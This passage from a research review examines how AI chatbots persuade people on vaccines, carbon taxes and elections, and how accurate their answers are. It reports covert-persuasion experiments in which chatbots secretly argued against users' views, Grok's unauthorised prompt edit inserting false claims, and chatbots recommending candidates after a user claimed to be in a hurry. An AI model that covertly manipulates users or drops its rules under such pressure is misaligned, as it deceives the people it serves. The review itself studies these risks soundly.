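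The accuracy of the AI's claims also depended on the subject. On a 100-point accuracy scale, the AI that supported Trump scored 22.5 points lower than the one that supported Harris. In Canada and Poland, the AI for the more right-wing candidate scored about 5 and 6 points lower, respectively. Another AI model did the scoring, but its ratings of news articles closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. A panel of Democrats and Republicans also generally agreed with its ratings of a sample of the claims. On psychedelics, the two sides did not detectably differ in accuracy. The election trials therefore don't show that a chatbot opposing a carbon tax would be less accurate than one supporting it.

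### How far the results apply outside a trial

Participants in these trials had agreed to take part in a study, usually for money, and no rival campaign interrupted them. In the *Levers* study, people could stop after two exchanges and still receive their fee, yet they averaged seven. Political conversations with AI can evidently hold people's attention once they begin, but this gives little indication of how many people would begin one unpaid. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* reports that the researchers thought this could limit the effect in practice. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes an experiment outside the usual survey setting, and its title gives the main result.

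Evidence is also mixed on whether conversation persuades people more than simpler methods do. In the *Levers* study, talking to GPT-4.5 was about 50% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI had an advantage over skilled people. But *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found no evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more persuasive than 30- to 60-second campaign videos. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly better than a generic one. The *Levers* study is far larger, so its comparison with written messages deserves more weight, but it did not test video.

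The choice of topics and participants also affects the results. Researchers picked the issues in the *Levers* study, and many people may have had only weak opinions about them. In the experiments that promoted conspiracy theories, participants chose the theory, but only people who were unsure could take part. A chatbot might have much less effect on a parent who is already confident that vaccines are safe.

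Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted and changed their answers to match. This can't explain the whole effect, because the aim should have been just as obvious when the AI avoided facts, and those conversations changed answers much less. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, but Lin and colleagues report that in the US experiment they told participants the AI was neutral and revealed its instructions only afterwards. If so, the US result is a better guide to hidden persuasion than to a chatbot that openly belongs to a campaign.

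A more basic criticism is that the trials measure what the AI wrote but not what people thought they were talking to. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, draw on their rereading of the conversations from the 2024 conspiracy experiment. Some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive for trusting official sources, and others said that liberals had programmed it. "I can't argue with a computer," one wrote. Wardle and her coauthors worry that a failed attempt to persuade someone could harden that person's beliefs, though the conversations alone can't show whether it did.

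The conspiracy experiments did measure trust in AI, and found larger effects among people who trusted it more. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, with GPT-4.1. They randomly assigned some participants to first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party, alongside a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other side. The warning reduced the change in belief by 28%. People who saw it wrote more and argued more.

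### A campaign against a vaccine law or a carbon tax

Opponents of a carbon tax could use a chatbot to argue against it with accurate claims about petrol prices, rural drivers and countries that have no such tax. An instruction to use only accurate claims would barely restrict the chatbot, and voters are entitled to hear that case. The opponents might not even need a chatbot that holds conversations. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, found that reading AI-written messages changed people's views on several policies, including a carbon tax.

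A campaign against a school vaccine requirement could also make an honest argument based on parental freedom. If it relied instead on the claim that vaccines cause autism, some models would resist making that claim and others would probably comply. An instruction to be accurate works only if the chatbot's operator chooses to include it. Safeguards in the leading companies' products would make such a campaign harder, but they would not apply to a small model that the campaign trained itself.

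Reach is likely to be the main limit on both campaigns. Suppose a chatbot moves its users by 10 points and 2% of voters try it. Average opinion then moves by 0.2 points, and the shift falls to 0.08 points after a month if 40% of the effect lasts. An advertisement that moves viewers by half a point and reaches 60% of voters has a larger initial effect, moving the average by 0.3 points. The chatbot would reach more voters if it were part of something they already used every day.

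Attacking the other side's chatbot may be cheaper than building one. If a health agency offered parents a chatbot to answer questions about the vaccine law, opponents could call it partisan, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's result suggests this might reduce the chatbot's effect by about a quarter, even if everything it said were true. The same warning could protect voters from a misleading chatbot, provided they knew who was running it. Supporters of the law would find a misleading chatbot harder to answer than a television advertisement, because its conversations are private.

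## How people use chatbots in ordinary life

ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reports that 49% of American adults in a February Pew survey had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% used one daily. In the same survey, only 13% used chatbots to get news (Pew Research Center, 2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute estimated from a survey that 13% of eligible voters in Britain asked chatbots for political information in 2024. Among chatbot users, the share was 32%. These figures imply that only about 40% of eligible voters used chatbots, a share that has almost certainly grown since.

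### Who asks about health, and how far they trust the answers

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of Americans use chatbots for at least one health purpose, such as working out what is causing a symptom or understanding a lab result. KFF (2026) found in May that 29% of adults asked AI about health at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

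Older people are catching up with younger people in using AI. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that the share of people aged 60 or over who used AI in their personal lives rose from 36% to 50% between April and November 2025. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports that the use of AI for health information has grown most among people aged 45 or over.

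In a KFF poll from early 2026, 69% of people who ask AI about health trusted it at least a fair amount for health information, while about eight in ten non-users had little or no trust in it. The gap may exist because good experiences build trust, or because people who distrust AI never try it. Few Americans trust it more than their doctor. *AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information* (Burke-Garcia, 2025) found that 6% trusted AI more than their own health care provider and 15% trusted it equally.

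According to KFF's *Poll* (2026) from March, 42% of people who had asked AI about their physical health did not follow up with a health professional. Skipping this step may be sensible after a question about a blister, but less so after one about vaccine side effects. In KFF's May survey, 69% of monthly users were confident they could tell true health information from false when it came from AI. Yet only 20% of Americans consider it easy to verify what AI tells them, according to the AP-NORC Center's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026). Some users may be judging answers by how plausible they sound.

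### Whether AI reaches people with false beliefs

Chatbots could correct vaccine myths only if people who believe the myths use them, and many do. KFF (2026) asked 2,480 adults in May whether the MMR vaccine has been proven to cause autism. Among people who asked AI about health at least weekly, 35% said the claim was definitely or probably true, compared with 20% of people who never did. The link remained after KFF adjusted for age, race, education, party and similar factors.

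By a rough estimate from KFF's figures, most people who lean towards the myth don't ask AI about health every week, though they are more likely to do so than other people. KFF's *Poll* (2026) from June found that 24% of people who have a health care provider they trust lean towards the myth, compared with 39% of people who don't. About 16% of adults have no such provider, so roughly 26% of all adults lean towards the myth. 20% of adults ask AI about health every week, and 35% of them lean towards the myth, which is 7% of all adults. This means about 27% of people who lean towards the myth ask AI about health every week, compared with about 18% of everyone else.

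The survey cannot show whether chatbots spread the myth, since parents who are already worried may ask many sources, including chatbots. The link with social media was stronger (37% of weekly users against 16% of people who never used it for health). The factors KFF lists do not include social media use, so the same people could account for part of both results. KFF reported no similar link between AI use and the belief that COVID-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus.

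In a KFF survey, fewer than one in ten adults said any of four vaccine myths was definitely true, and at least half answered "probably true" or "probably false" to each. KFF places 31% of adults in a "mixed middle" who accept some of the myths, reject others and are often unsure. This group includes 45% of parents who have skipped or delayed a recommended vaccine. People who ask AI about health are somewhat more likely than others to be in this group, so chatbots reach many people who might still change their minds.

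This middle group includes 44% of Republicans and 18% of Democrats, but those figures do not show which party's voters use chatbots more. KFF's report on AI use breaks down its results by age, race, education and income, but not by party. The surveys differ slightly on education. Pew found more use for health among graduates and people with high incomes, while KFF found that about three in ten people at every level of education and income used AI for health monthly. Neither result suggests that only well-educated people use chatbots.

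Distrust of AI keeps more people from using chatbots. Pew found that 21% of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI use chatbots for health, compared with 60% of those who are more excited. Distrust of doctors may lead people to use them, but the evidence is indirect. NORC reports that people without regular access to care trust AI slightly more, and 18% of the users in KFF's March poll said a major reason they asked AI was that they had no regular doctor or couldn't get an appointment. These people may trust doctors but be unable to see one.

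### What people ask about politics

Surveys depend on what people remember, but researchers can also read some conversations directly. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) analysed 4.30 million conversations from three public collections, dating from 2023 to 2025. A language model labelled each user's messages, and people checked a sample of 3,000. Zu counted a message as political if it concerned government or public power, from elections to benefit forms.

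By this broad definition, 3.9% of conversations were political. The share was 18.7% in a collection of conversations that users chose to publish, and 3.3% in the largest collection, which came from a free chatbot service whose users agreed to share their data. These figures may be too high, because human coders disagreed with 23% of the "political" labels in the sample they checked.

The conversations contained 248,935 political messages from users, which break down as follows:

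| Purpose | Share of political messages |
|---|---|
| Seeking information or an explanation | 64.7% |
| Writing or editing a text | 13.0% |
| Summarising, translating or extracting from a document | 11.8% |
| Expressing an opinion or arguing | 9.4% |
| Organising, mobilising or getting help with an agency | About 1% |

Users rarely told the chatbot their own opinions. In the largest collection, they did so in only 8.2% of political conversations. Most of these conversations therefore gave a sycophantic chatbot little to agree with, although a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may already have a record of the user's views.

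Zu's main results do not include a figure for science policy. A question about a carbon tax would fall into a broad category such as policy and legislation, which made up 18.7% of political conversations in the largest collection. A conversation only about whether the measles vaccine is safe would probably not count as political.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* cites newer figures from Anthropic that show a similar pattern just before the 2026 midterm elections. In the last week of September, about 0.51% of American conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

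These low percentages are compatible with AISI's finding that a third of chatbot users had asked about politics. If someone has ten conversations a week for eight weeks, and each has a 0.51% chance of being about the election, the chance that at least one is about the election is about 34%. In practice, a few keen users probably account for many of the election conversations, which would lower the share of people who have one.

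### An eight-week test of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks* studied what happens when a chatbot tries to persuade people who came to it for other reasons. The researchers emailed nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to offer them a free chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

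For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version of the chatbot with a secret instruction about universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Whenever a conversation touched on a subject like jobs, taxes or poverty, the chatbot was to add a sentence or two against the user's own view of basic income, at most once per conversation. The other two groups used the chatbot without this instruction. At the end, 632 of these people were also due to have one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, as in an ordinary persuasion trial.

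| Outcome | Covert chatbot for eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Estimated change in a vote on basic income | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Words in sentences naming basic income (median per conversation) | 54 | 212 |
| Increase in users' sense that it was trying to persuade them | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |

The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, just a third of its users had seen the subject mentioned, so the researchers gave all participants a daily economics story and suggested topics to discuss. That raised the share to 60%. The other 40% never encountered the argument, even though the researchers had chosen a subject that comes up easily and paid participants to have ten conversations a week.

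But rarity explains only part of the small effect. Some mentions were too hedged to argue the assigned side, and the covert chatbot raised the share of people who encountered a real argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 SD on the people the argument reached. Reaching everyone would have roughly doubled the overall effect, to about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats suggested more openings for the argument encountered more than twice as many arguments as people with few openings, but their views did not change more.

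One or two sentences in an answer about something else are apparently much less convincing than a conversation about the subject. Timing may matter too, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas people might have seen the covert argument weeks before the final survey. Among people who had talked to the chatbot about money or work within a day of that survey, the covert effect was 0.099 SD. That comparison is not fully randomised, because people chose when to have those conversations. The researchers also cancelled a planned follow-up, so the experiment does not show how long either effect lasted.

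Users of the covert chatbot rated it as more biased than users of the ordinary chatbot rated theirs. They were also less willing to recommend it or to keep using it, by about 0.11 SD in each case. They did not use it detectably less during the experiment, but they were being paid.

### What this means for harm and for correction

A company that secretly instructed its chatbot to include arguments against a carbon tax would probably change few votes. The experiment estimated an effect of 1 percentage point, but the margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7, which does not rule out an effect large enough to decide a close referendum. A company could also use stronger methods than a restrained system prompt, such as training the model to persuade. The researchers argue that more forceful or frequent arguments would make the attempt easier to detect.

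The same limits apply to accurate information. If a health agency persuaded a company to have its chatbot add a sentence about vaccine safety to conversations about children's sleep, most parents would probably learn little from it, and some might find it intrusive. Trials of AI corrections have found large effects, but in people whom researchers had asked to discuss the subject at length.

About 7% of adults use AI weekly and lean towards the MMR myth. If half of them asked a chatbot about it, and the answer persuaded a fifth of those who asked that it was false, the share of all adults who lean towards the myth would fall by 0.7 points, from about 26% to 25%. Doubling either the number who ask or the share of them who change their minds would double the fall.

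### How far the result applies to vaccines

Parents ask chatbots about vaccines, so a slanted chatbot would not have to wait for a chance to bring up the subject, and it could write several paragraphs on it without seeming odd. The basic-income result therefore probably understates how much such a chatbot could change beliefs about vaccines among the people who ask.

A shorter experiment on the same platform, run in July 2026 before the main one, is a better guide. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. They secretly instructed it to argue to a random half that social media is good for mental health, and to give the rest a balanced account. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD, five times the effect of the covert arguments about basic income. The difference fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and had almost disappeared after nine.

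The slanted version also reduced people's agreement that scientists consider social media harmful, by 0.19 SD at first and about 0.1 SD eight weeks later. The researchers had not registered this analysis in advance. A chatbot that played down scientists' agreement on vaccines might have a similar effect on parents who asked it. But the participants discussed social media because the researchers paid them to, and a parent with a real decision to make might read more critically or also ask a doctor.

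The effect of a slanted answer also depends on how firm people's opinions already are. The researchers chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it. Some people have firmer views on vaccines. Depending on the myth, between 31% and 44% of adults told KFF it was definitely false, and a slanted answer would probably move them less. The many adults who answered "probably" may be easier to move in either direction.

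The surveys do not show how many of the people who ask AI about health ask about vaccines. That number would need to be large for accurate or misleading answers to change national opinion, but the answers given to a few hundred parents in one town could affect whether measles spreads in its schools.

Carbon taxes are more like basic income, in that few people have a personal reason to ask about them. On the experimental platform, 1.8% of conversations concerned economic problems, 0.3% immigration and 0.04% abortion. A referendum might prompt more questions, though perhaps not many more. During the experiment, Californians were preparing to vote on 14 ballot propositions as well as for candidates, but only 0.74% of conversations concerned the midterm elections.

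## The accuracy of chatbot answers and who controls them

The more common risk for most chatbot users is a wrong answer, since they are probably not talking to a model with secret instructions to persuade them. Researchers estimate this risk through audits, in which they ask chatbots a fixed list of questions and check the answers against a reference.

### Audits of vaccine answers

Chatbots handled common vaccine questions fairly well even in 2023. For *Can ChatGPT Counter Vaccine Hesitancy?*, Koh, Ngiam and colleagues (2025) put 15 common worries to GPT-3.5 in October of that year. It answered that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism and traced the idea to a discredited 1998 study. Its faults were mostly omissions. For example, in reply to a question from a 28-year-old man, it listed the benefits of the HPV vaccine but did not mention that US guidelines routinely recommended it only for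 men up to 26.

Reis, Bayer and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, tested whether chatbots would refute a myth even when the user already believed it. They took 11 myths from a list by Germany's public health institute and asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 about each one twice, once asking whether it was true and once claiming that experts agreed with it and requesting supporting evidence. Two medical experts judged that all 66 answers refuted the myth.

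The researchers work for Pfizer, which sells vaccines, but they published the ratings for others to check. The small number of answers is a bigger limitation. Chatbots that got 4% of such questions wrong would still answer 66 in a row correctly about 7% of the time. The answers were also hard to read, especially when the user claimed to believe the myth. Claude's answers to those prompts scored 21 on a readability scale where a score below 30 means the text suits university graduates.

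*Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models* (Siebielec and Raciborski, 2026) was a broader test, with 90 multiple-choice questions in Polish from a public health website. In March 2026, Gemini got 98% right, DeepSeek 97%, Copilot 92% and ChatGPT 86%. All four got the same question about the chickenpox vaccine wrong. ChatGPT and Copilot, which both ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.3, also shared mistakes about COVID-19 vaccines and recent changes to Poland's vaccination schedule. The questions dated from May 2025, so the answer key may have been out of date on the schedule.

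### Sceptical users and longer conversations

A chatbot that refutes a myth once might still give way if the user keeps objecting. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested how three small models that anyone can download responded to sceptical users on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. None retreated from climate science after a single sceptical message. One, Llama, used almost three times as many phrases asserting the consensus when the user sounded strongly sceptical as when they sounded neutral. But its rebuttals of vaccine myths contained slightly fewer such phrases.

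In longer conversations, where the user grew more sceptical about climate change over five rounds, Llama became firmer in correcting myths but less firm in stating basic facts.

Counting phrases is a crude measure, since an answer with fewer of them can be just as accurate. When another model graded the replies to single messages for accuracy and false balance, the scores hardly changed. Llama and the other two models are much smaller and older than those used in today's popular chatbots. Still, the five-round results are a reason to test popular chatbots in longer conversations, which Reis and colleagues did not do.

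### Summaries that claim too much

An answer can also state a real finding too broadly. Suppose a trial finds that a flu vaccine reduced hospital admissions among people over 65 in one winter. The summary "the flu vaccine prevents hospital admissions" leaves out the age group, the season and the size of the effect. Researchers call such an unqualified statement a generic.

In a 2025 study, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee found that language models often turned qualified claims into generic ones when summarising scientific texts. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by people.

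In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) then studied how readers interpret such statements. They showed 432 people 18 research conclusions, such as that statins reduce the risk of major heart problems, and asked how widely each applied and how credible it was. Lay people rated the generics as broader and more credible than most scientists did, and ChatGPT and DeepSeek rated them higher still. A lay reader may therefore broaden a claim that a chatbot's summary has already broadened. Such a summary drops the details a legislator needs to decide which age groups a vaccine requirement should cover.

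### Audits before the 2026 US elections

Several of the largest recent audits tested chatbots' answers about elections. In June 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, collected 2,400 answers from six models in English and Spanish. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) checked the answers about voting procedures against official sources in ten states.

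In October, the Dewey Square Group tested seven AI products for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) gives the main results in a summary of NPR's reporting. Two other audits are the States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* and a Forum AI study described in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

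| Source | What counted as a failure | Answers that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Bot Mutiny | Wrong or outdated | 13.9% |
| Bot Mutiny | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, English answers | Wrong or outdated | 12% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, English answers | Wrong, outdated or incomplete | 29% |
| Bloomberg Government | At least one factual error | 36% |
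| Bloomberg Government | A fault in accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |
| States United Democracy Center, early 2026 | A verifiable factual error | 0% |

### Why the error rates differ so much

Much of the difference comes from what auditors count as an error. Forum AI's figure rises from 36% to 90% when it includes bias and poor sources. The 0% in the last row does not count omissions, and CyberScoop reports that in the same study, ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates in primaries for governor 88.9% of the time.

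Error rates also depend on the questions asked. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue picked its ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so its error rates are probably higher than the national average. The Washington Post set an even harder task by asking chatbots for voter guides to particular addresses. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the chatbots failed to find the congressional district 48% of the time and got it wrong in 22% of the remaining cases, which means they gave the right district only about 41% of the time.

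Health audits vary for the same reason. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, a 2025 study of four chatbots, physicians judged between 21.6% and 43.2% of answers problematic. The questions were requests for personal medical advice, which often depends on details the patient has not mentioned, whereas the answer to whether vaccines cause autism is the same for everyone.

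An average can also hide large differences between chatbots. In the Dewey Square audit, Claude gave wrong or outdated information on voting questions about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Results can also change within months. In a preliminary round in late 2025, States United found error rates of 6.9% for Google's AI and 8.2% for ChatGPT, and both later fell to zero.

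Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. Anthropic objected that the Dewey Square researchers had reached Claude partly through an API, a connection for software developers, so some safeguards may have been inactive. The researchers replied that they had compared answers from the API and the website and found them similar. CBS News reported in 2024 that Meta had dismissed an earlier audit because it tested a developers' model and not the company's public chatbot.

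Web search can also make a large difference. De la Fuente and colleagues turned it on, but the models did not always use it. A third of the answers that cited no sources were complete, compared with 71% of all English answers. Searching may not have caused this difference, because the models may have skipped it more often on certain questions.

### Voting deadlines and settled science

A high error rate on voting deadlines is weak evidence that chatbots are wrong about vaccines or the climate. Deadlines differ between states and change between elections, and old pages stay online. Five of the six models gave Arizona's deadline for fixing a mismatched signature on a mail ballot as five business days, but a temporary law had changed it from five business days to five calendar days for 2026. By contrast, the finding that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism is well documented and has not changed.

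In the same audit, when users introduced false or misleading claims about election fraud and security, the six models refuted them in 91% of English answers and affirmed them in only 1%. The researchers think the models did best on past fraud claims because journalists had already checked them in detail. The models did worse on less documented concerns, and five of the six failed to refute a claim about illegal ballot collection in North Carolina.

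News is also harder for chatbots than settled science, because they may find a false story before anyone has corrected it. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025. A year later, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that every chatbot tested rejected a false Russian story about the shelling of a monastery.

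Technical policy questions often combine settled science with details that change, such as deadlines. A chatbot may explain the greenhouse effect correctly but give last year's carbon tax rate. Voters need both kinds of fact, so auditors should report a separate error rate for each.

### Grok and the companies' own rules

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about other subjects. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* gives baseball and sinus treatments as examples of those subjects. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation. One edit had therefore changed what the chatbot told many people at once, which is the danger of many people relying on the same source. Users noticed because the claims had nothing to do with their questions. A slanted paragraph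 in an answer about South African politics would have been much harder to spot.

Some companies publish rules for how their models should answer. OpenAI's Model Spec tells the company's models to take an objective point of view by default. When a subject has several serious perspectives, a model should describe them fairly and indicate how much support each has. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, asks Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. This restraint applies only to disagreements that rest on values or ambiguous evidence. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly.

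Under either set of rules, a chatbot should tell a parent that vaccines don't cause autism but should not decide for her whether schools may exclude unvaccinated children. The rules are harder to apply to questions such as how many jobs a carbon tax would eliminate, because economists disagree and the company has to judge how clear the evidence is.

A model may also fail to follow its published rules. NPR asked five chatbots which candidates in New York to vote for, and all five initially declined. When the user claimed to be in a hurry, four of them listed candidates who matched the stated views of a liberal or conservative voter. Bot Mutiny quotes Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a policy institute, saying that a rule against recommending candidates "has to work every time."

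OpenAI replied that the test deliberately sought a particular response and did not represent ordinary use. Anthropic said that Claude's lists had applied the criteria in the prompts, and that it had recently updated Claude's default instructions to improve answers to voters seeking advice. The update may well have improved those answers, but it also shows how easily a company can change how its chatbot handles a political question.

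### Government pressure on AI answers

An executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires language models bought by US federal agencies to be truthful and to give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. They must also be ideologically neutral, and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma they must not favour. It allows companies to disclose any built-in ideological judgements, for instance by showing the agency the model's system prompt.

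The order does not regulate what chatbots tell the public. But a company that sells to the government may prefer to train one model for everyone, so the conditions could also influence the public version.

In its AI Action Plan, also from July 2025, the government told the federal standards agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework for managing AI risks. Removing them takes away an official reason for companies to treat misinformation as a risk, but the framework is voluntary, so this does not stop chatbots from explaining climate science or correcting vaccine myths.

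Neither document calls for chatbots to dispute scientific findings, and a requirement to be truthful should protect accurate answers. But officials who buy a model have to decide what counts as true. When the CDC changed its page on vaccines and autism, a health department spokesman defended the new text as "gold standard, evidence-based science", according to Bloomberg Law's *CDC Breaks from Medical Consensus on Vaccine-Autism Link*. An official who accepted that description could rate a chatbot as less truthful for stating the scientific consensus.

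### When an official source changes

*Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims*, in The Transmitter, reports that the CDC changed its page on vaccines and autism on 19 November 2025. According to KFF Health News, the page kept its old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", but added an asterisk and a notice. Senator Bill Cassidy had said that Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s confirmation as health secretary came with a promise not to remove such statements. A chatbot that searched the changed page would find a heading that contradicted the text below it.

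No one seems to have published a test of how chatbots' answers changed afterwards. A model that relied on older training text would probably still give the consensus answer. One that searched the web might give the CDC more weight, since models tend to follow a source that looks reliable even when it contradicts the user. In the audit of voting answers, 95% of the sources GPT-5.5 cited were from government. Relying on government sources probably helps with election deadlines but could make answers less accurate when an agency departs from the evidence.

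The nearest evidence comes from the Polish audit. In March 2026, four months after the change, ChatGPT and Copilot still recommended the CDC as a source of vaccine information. Gemini and DeepSeek recommended the European disease agency instead. The audit does not show whether any of them would have repeated the CDC's new claim.

Researchers could test this directly at little cost by asking each chatbot whether vaccines cause autism, with web search on and off, and then repeating the question with a link to the CDC page. They would need to check whether each answer was accurate and whether it included the fact that the CDC now disagrees with most scientists.

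Auditors depend on official sources too. Koh and colleagues marked ChatGPT's answers partly against recommendations from the CDC's vaccine committee, whose members Kennedy dismissed in 2025. An auditor using that method today could mark an accurate answer wrong if the committee's advice conflicted with the evidence. Comparing the advice of several countries' health agencies with reviews of the research would reduce this risk.

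### Proposed remedies

Independent audits are the most direct check, provided that auditors test the public version of a chatbot and repeat each question. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once, although the same model can answer differently each time. Auditors also need large samples to detect rare errors. To be reasonably confident that a chatbot's error rate is below 1%, they would need about 300 randomly chosen answers without a mistake. An audit's result no longer applies once the company updates the model.

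Publishing system prompts would make a change like Grok's easier to find. After the May 2025 episode, xAI said it would publish Grok's prompts. Outsiders could then see an instruction to argue against carbon taxes, for example, but they would need a way to confirm that the published prompt was the one in use. They also couldn't detect a slant that came from training by reading the prompt. An instruction to use only accurate claims would not remove such a slant, because a chatbot can mislead with true statements.

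Cited sources let a user check an answer, though few people click on them. Citations are also a poor sign of accuracy. In answers about voting procedures, Gemini cited three times as many sources as GPT-5.5, and a much smaller share of Gemini's sources were government pages, yet these were the two most accurate of the six models tested. The audit *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* found no incorrect information in the chatbots' answers, and the references were real, but some of the links were broken or irrelevant.

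Campaigns can exploit chatbots' reliance on the web by publishing pages for them to repeat. When the Dewey Square researchers asked about criticisms made by candidates' opponents, the chatbots generally used less trustworthy sites. A carbon tax campaign would produce many such criticisms, so a link is useful only if the reader can tell who wrote the page and who paid for it.

Competition between providers offers the best protection against interference by a single company, because an instruction in Grok's prompt doesn't affect ChatGPT or Claude. It protects much less against errors that the models share. All six models gave outdated information about undated mail ballots in Pennsylvania in at least one language, so switching between them would not reliably have helped. Competition could even make answers less accurate if users choose the chatbot that agrees with them most.

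Many factual errors may be simpler to correct at the source than in each chatbot. De la Fuente and colleagues advise election officials to remove outdated pages and make current ones easy for search tools to read. State health departments could do the same for vaccine exemption rules, and tax authorities for carbon tax rates.
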